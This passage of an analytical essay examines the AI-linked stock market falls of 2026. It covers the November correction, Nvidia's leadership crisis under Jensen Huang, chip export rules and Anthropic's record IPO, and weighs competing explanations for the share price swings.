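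The February fall isn't evidence that AI is overhyped, because the sellers believed AI would soon be good enough to take over paid work. Whether or not they were right about Datadog, technology shares can fall because investors expect too much of AI as well as because they expect too little.

### South Korea and China in the summer

The next falls were in markets more closely tied to the AI industry. On June 5 the Nasdaq suddenly dropped. *Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999* (Lichtenberg, 2026) called the drop a crack in a story that had seemed "almost bulletproof". South Korea's stock market crashed that month and again in July.

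South Korea is unusually exposed because two memory-chip makers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, make up a large part of its market. They compete with Micron, the one company in Sarkar and Wells's sample whose share price was clearly explosive. Memory has a long history of booms and busts, because shortages raise prices and profits sharply and manufacturers respond by building factories that all start producing at about the same time. Investors who had come to believe that AI memory would always be scarce had a lot to lose if the shortage turned out to be part of an ordinary cycle.

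In China, the worst-hit companies were Zhipu AI and MiniMax, whose shares fell in July after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Their investors were reacting to a rival's success rather than to weak demand for AI.

### The November correction

The S&P 500 set a record on October 6. On November 5, shares tied to AI data centers fell in what AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) calls a wipeout. By mid-November, 34 percent of the fund managers in Bank of America's survey named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk (an unlikely but very damaging event), according to EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026).

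The worst day was Friday, November 20, when the S&P 500 fell 3.59 percent to 6,918, its seventh loss in a row, and closed more than 10 percent below its record (Lichtenberg 2026, *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*). Between a quarter and a third of the index's fall since October came that day. The Nasdaq Composite lost all its gains for the year, and Micron, Broadcom, Nvidia and AMD each lost roughly 12 to 14 percent. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was up at midday, which led one analyst to write that money was leaving technology but not the market, but by the close the Dow was also in a correction.

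AI shares had also produced most of the year's gains, according to AP's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026). A few companies are now so large that the S&P 500 rises and falls with their share prices.

#### Four explanations

People blamed the fall on doubts about AI spending, trouble at Nvidia, rules on chip exports and the US midterm elections. Each should have hurt different shares.

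| Explanation | What it should hit hardest | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts about AI spending | Chipmakers everywhere, data-center owners, AI borrowers | All three came under pressure |
| Nvidia's leadership crisis | Nvidia, with little harm to its rivals | Micron, Broadcom and AMD fell about as much on November 20 |
| Chip export rules | Chipmakers and their suppliers | They fell, but so did Anthropic |
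| Midterm elections | US shares in general | Taiwan had its worst week since 1997 |

Doubts about spending fit the fall in share prices best. Reuters cited worries about slower data-center construction and higher borrowing costs. SpaceX had to offer a yield of 8.3 percent to sell $32 billion of debt. Luke Lango, the analyst who had seen money leaving only technology, took this as a sign that weaker AI borrowers would struggle to raise money. Taiwan's index, which depends heavily on TSMC, fell 5.65 percent on the Friday, and Japan's and South Korea's each fell about 5 percent.

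The election on November 3 is the weakest explanation. The S&P 500 had peaked four weeks earlier, and an American election does not readily explain why chip shares led the fall in Taipei and Seoul. Politics did matter in a narrower way. On the day of the worst fall, President Donald Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad.

Export rules are a more plausible explanation. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule removes some demand for chips, however good the models are. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic's shares fell about 9 percent on November 20, since having fewer Chinese customers should make computing power cheaper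 for other buyers, such as Anthropic.

Most analysts expected the market to recover, and the record of past corrections was somewhat reassuring. Chris Larkin of the broker E*Trade noted that only five of the 15 corrections from record highs since 1983, or one in three, had turned into bear markets, usually defined as falls of at least 20 percent.

#### Nvidia's own troubles

Nvidia had problems that no other chipmaker shared. On October 29 The New York Times reported that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a "close relationship" with a suspected Chinese spy. *Nvidia sinks after report implicates CEO Jensen Huang in 2nd affair* (Mills and Bomey, 2026) reports that the company had lost about $1 trillion of market value by November 11. The board had begun an investigation, and Huang resigned the next day. Late in November Nvidia's shares were about 48 percent below their peak, according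 to 中财网.

Nvidia then reinstated Huang after Trump intervened, and its value rose by nearly $1 trillion, according to *Nvidia Stock Slaughtered After Jensen Huang's Disastrous Testimony* (Tangermann, 2026). If news about one executive can move the price that much in both directions, much of Nvidia's fall is weak evidence about demand for its chips. Some of the initial $1 trillion loss had another cause, though, because the November 5 sell-off in data-center shares happened in the same two weeks.

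The crisis can explain only a small part of the wider correction. If the companies in the S&P 500 were worth about $65 trillion at the October peak, a loss of $1 trillion at Nvidia would lower the index by about 1.5 percent. The index had also begun to fall before October 29.

On December 3 Huang testified in the Senate about the smuggling of Nvidia's chips to China. The shares fell nearly 9 percent the next morning and were then down 25 percent for the year. Nvidia was also late with its full quarterly filing, which it normally submits on the day it announces its results. It said it needed an extra review of its risk disclosures. Investors could not yet check the announced revenue against the full accounts, though the delay doesn't show that the figure was wrong. Critics quoted by Tangermann say that as much as 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue came from demand linked to China. If they are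 right, some of the sales that optimists cite as evidence of demand for AI may depend on how strictly the US enforces its export rules.

### Anthropic's first two weeks

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each on November 19 and raised about $81 billion, a record for an initial public offering. The price rose 17 percent on the first day, to about $97, and fell to about $88 on the second. Within a week it was below $83, Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By December 4 it was roughly $120, about 45 percent above the offer price, according to Forlini.

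A successful listing during a correction suggests that investors had not turned against AI as a whole. The recovery also came as reports spread that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, so some investors may have been moving money from companies that depend on OpenAI to its strongest competitor.

The size of the swings matters more than their direction. Anthropic's prospectus had been public since October, yet its market value changed by hundreds of billions of dollars within about two weeks. With a discount rate of 8 percent, investors could justify a price rise from $83 to $120 by raising their forecast of long-run growth from 5 percent a year to 5.9 percent, and no test can show which forecast is right.

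The price also reflects the views of relatively few people. Anthropic sold only about 6 percent of the company, so the buyers who valued it most could set the price for the remaining shares too. Employees and early investors usually can't sell until several months after a listing, and the price will be better evidence of the company's value once they can.
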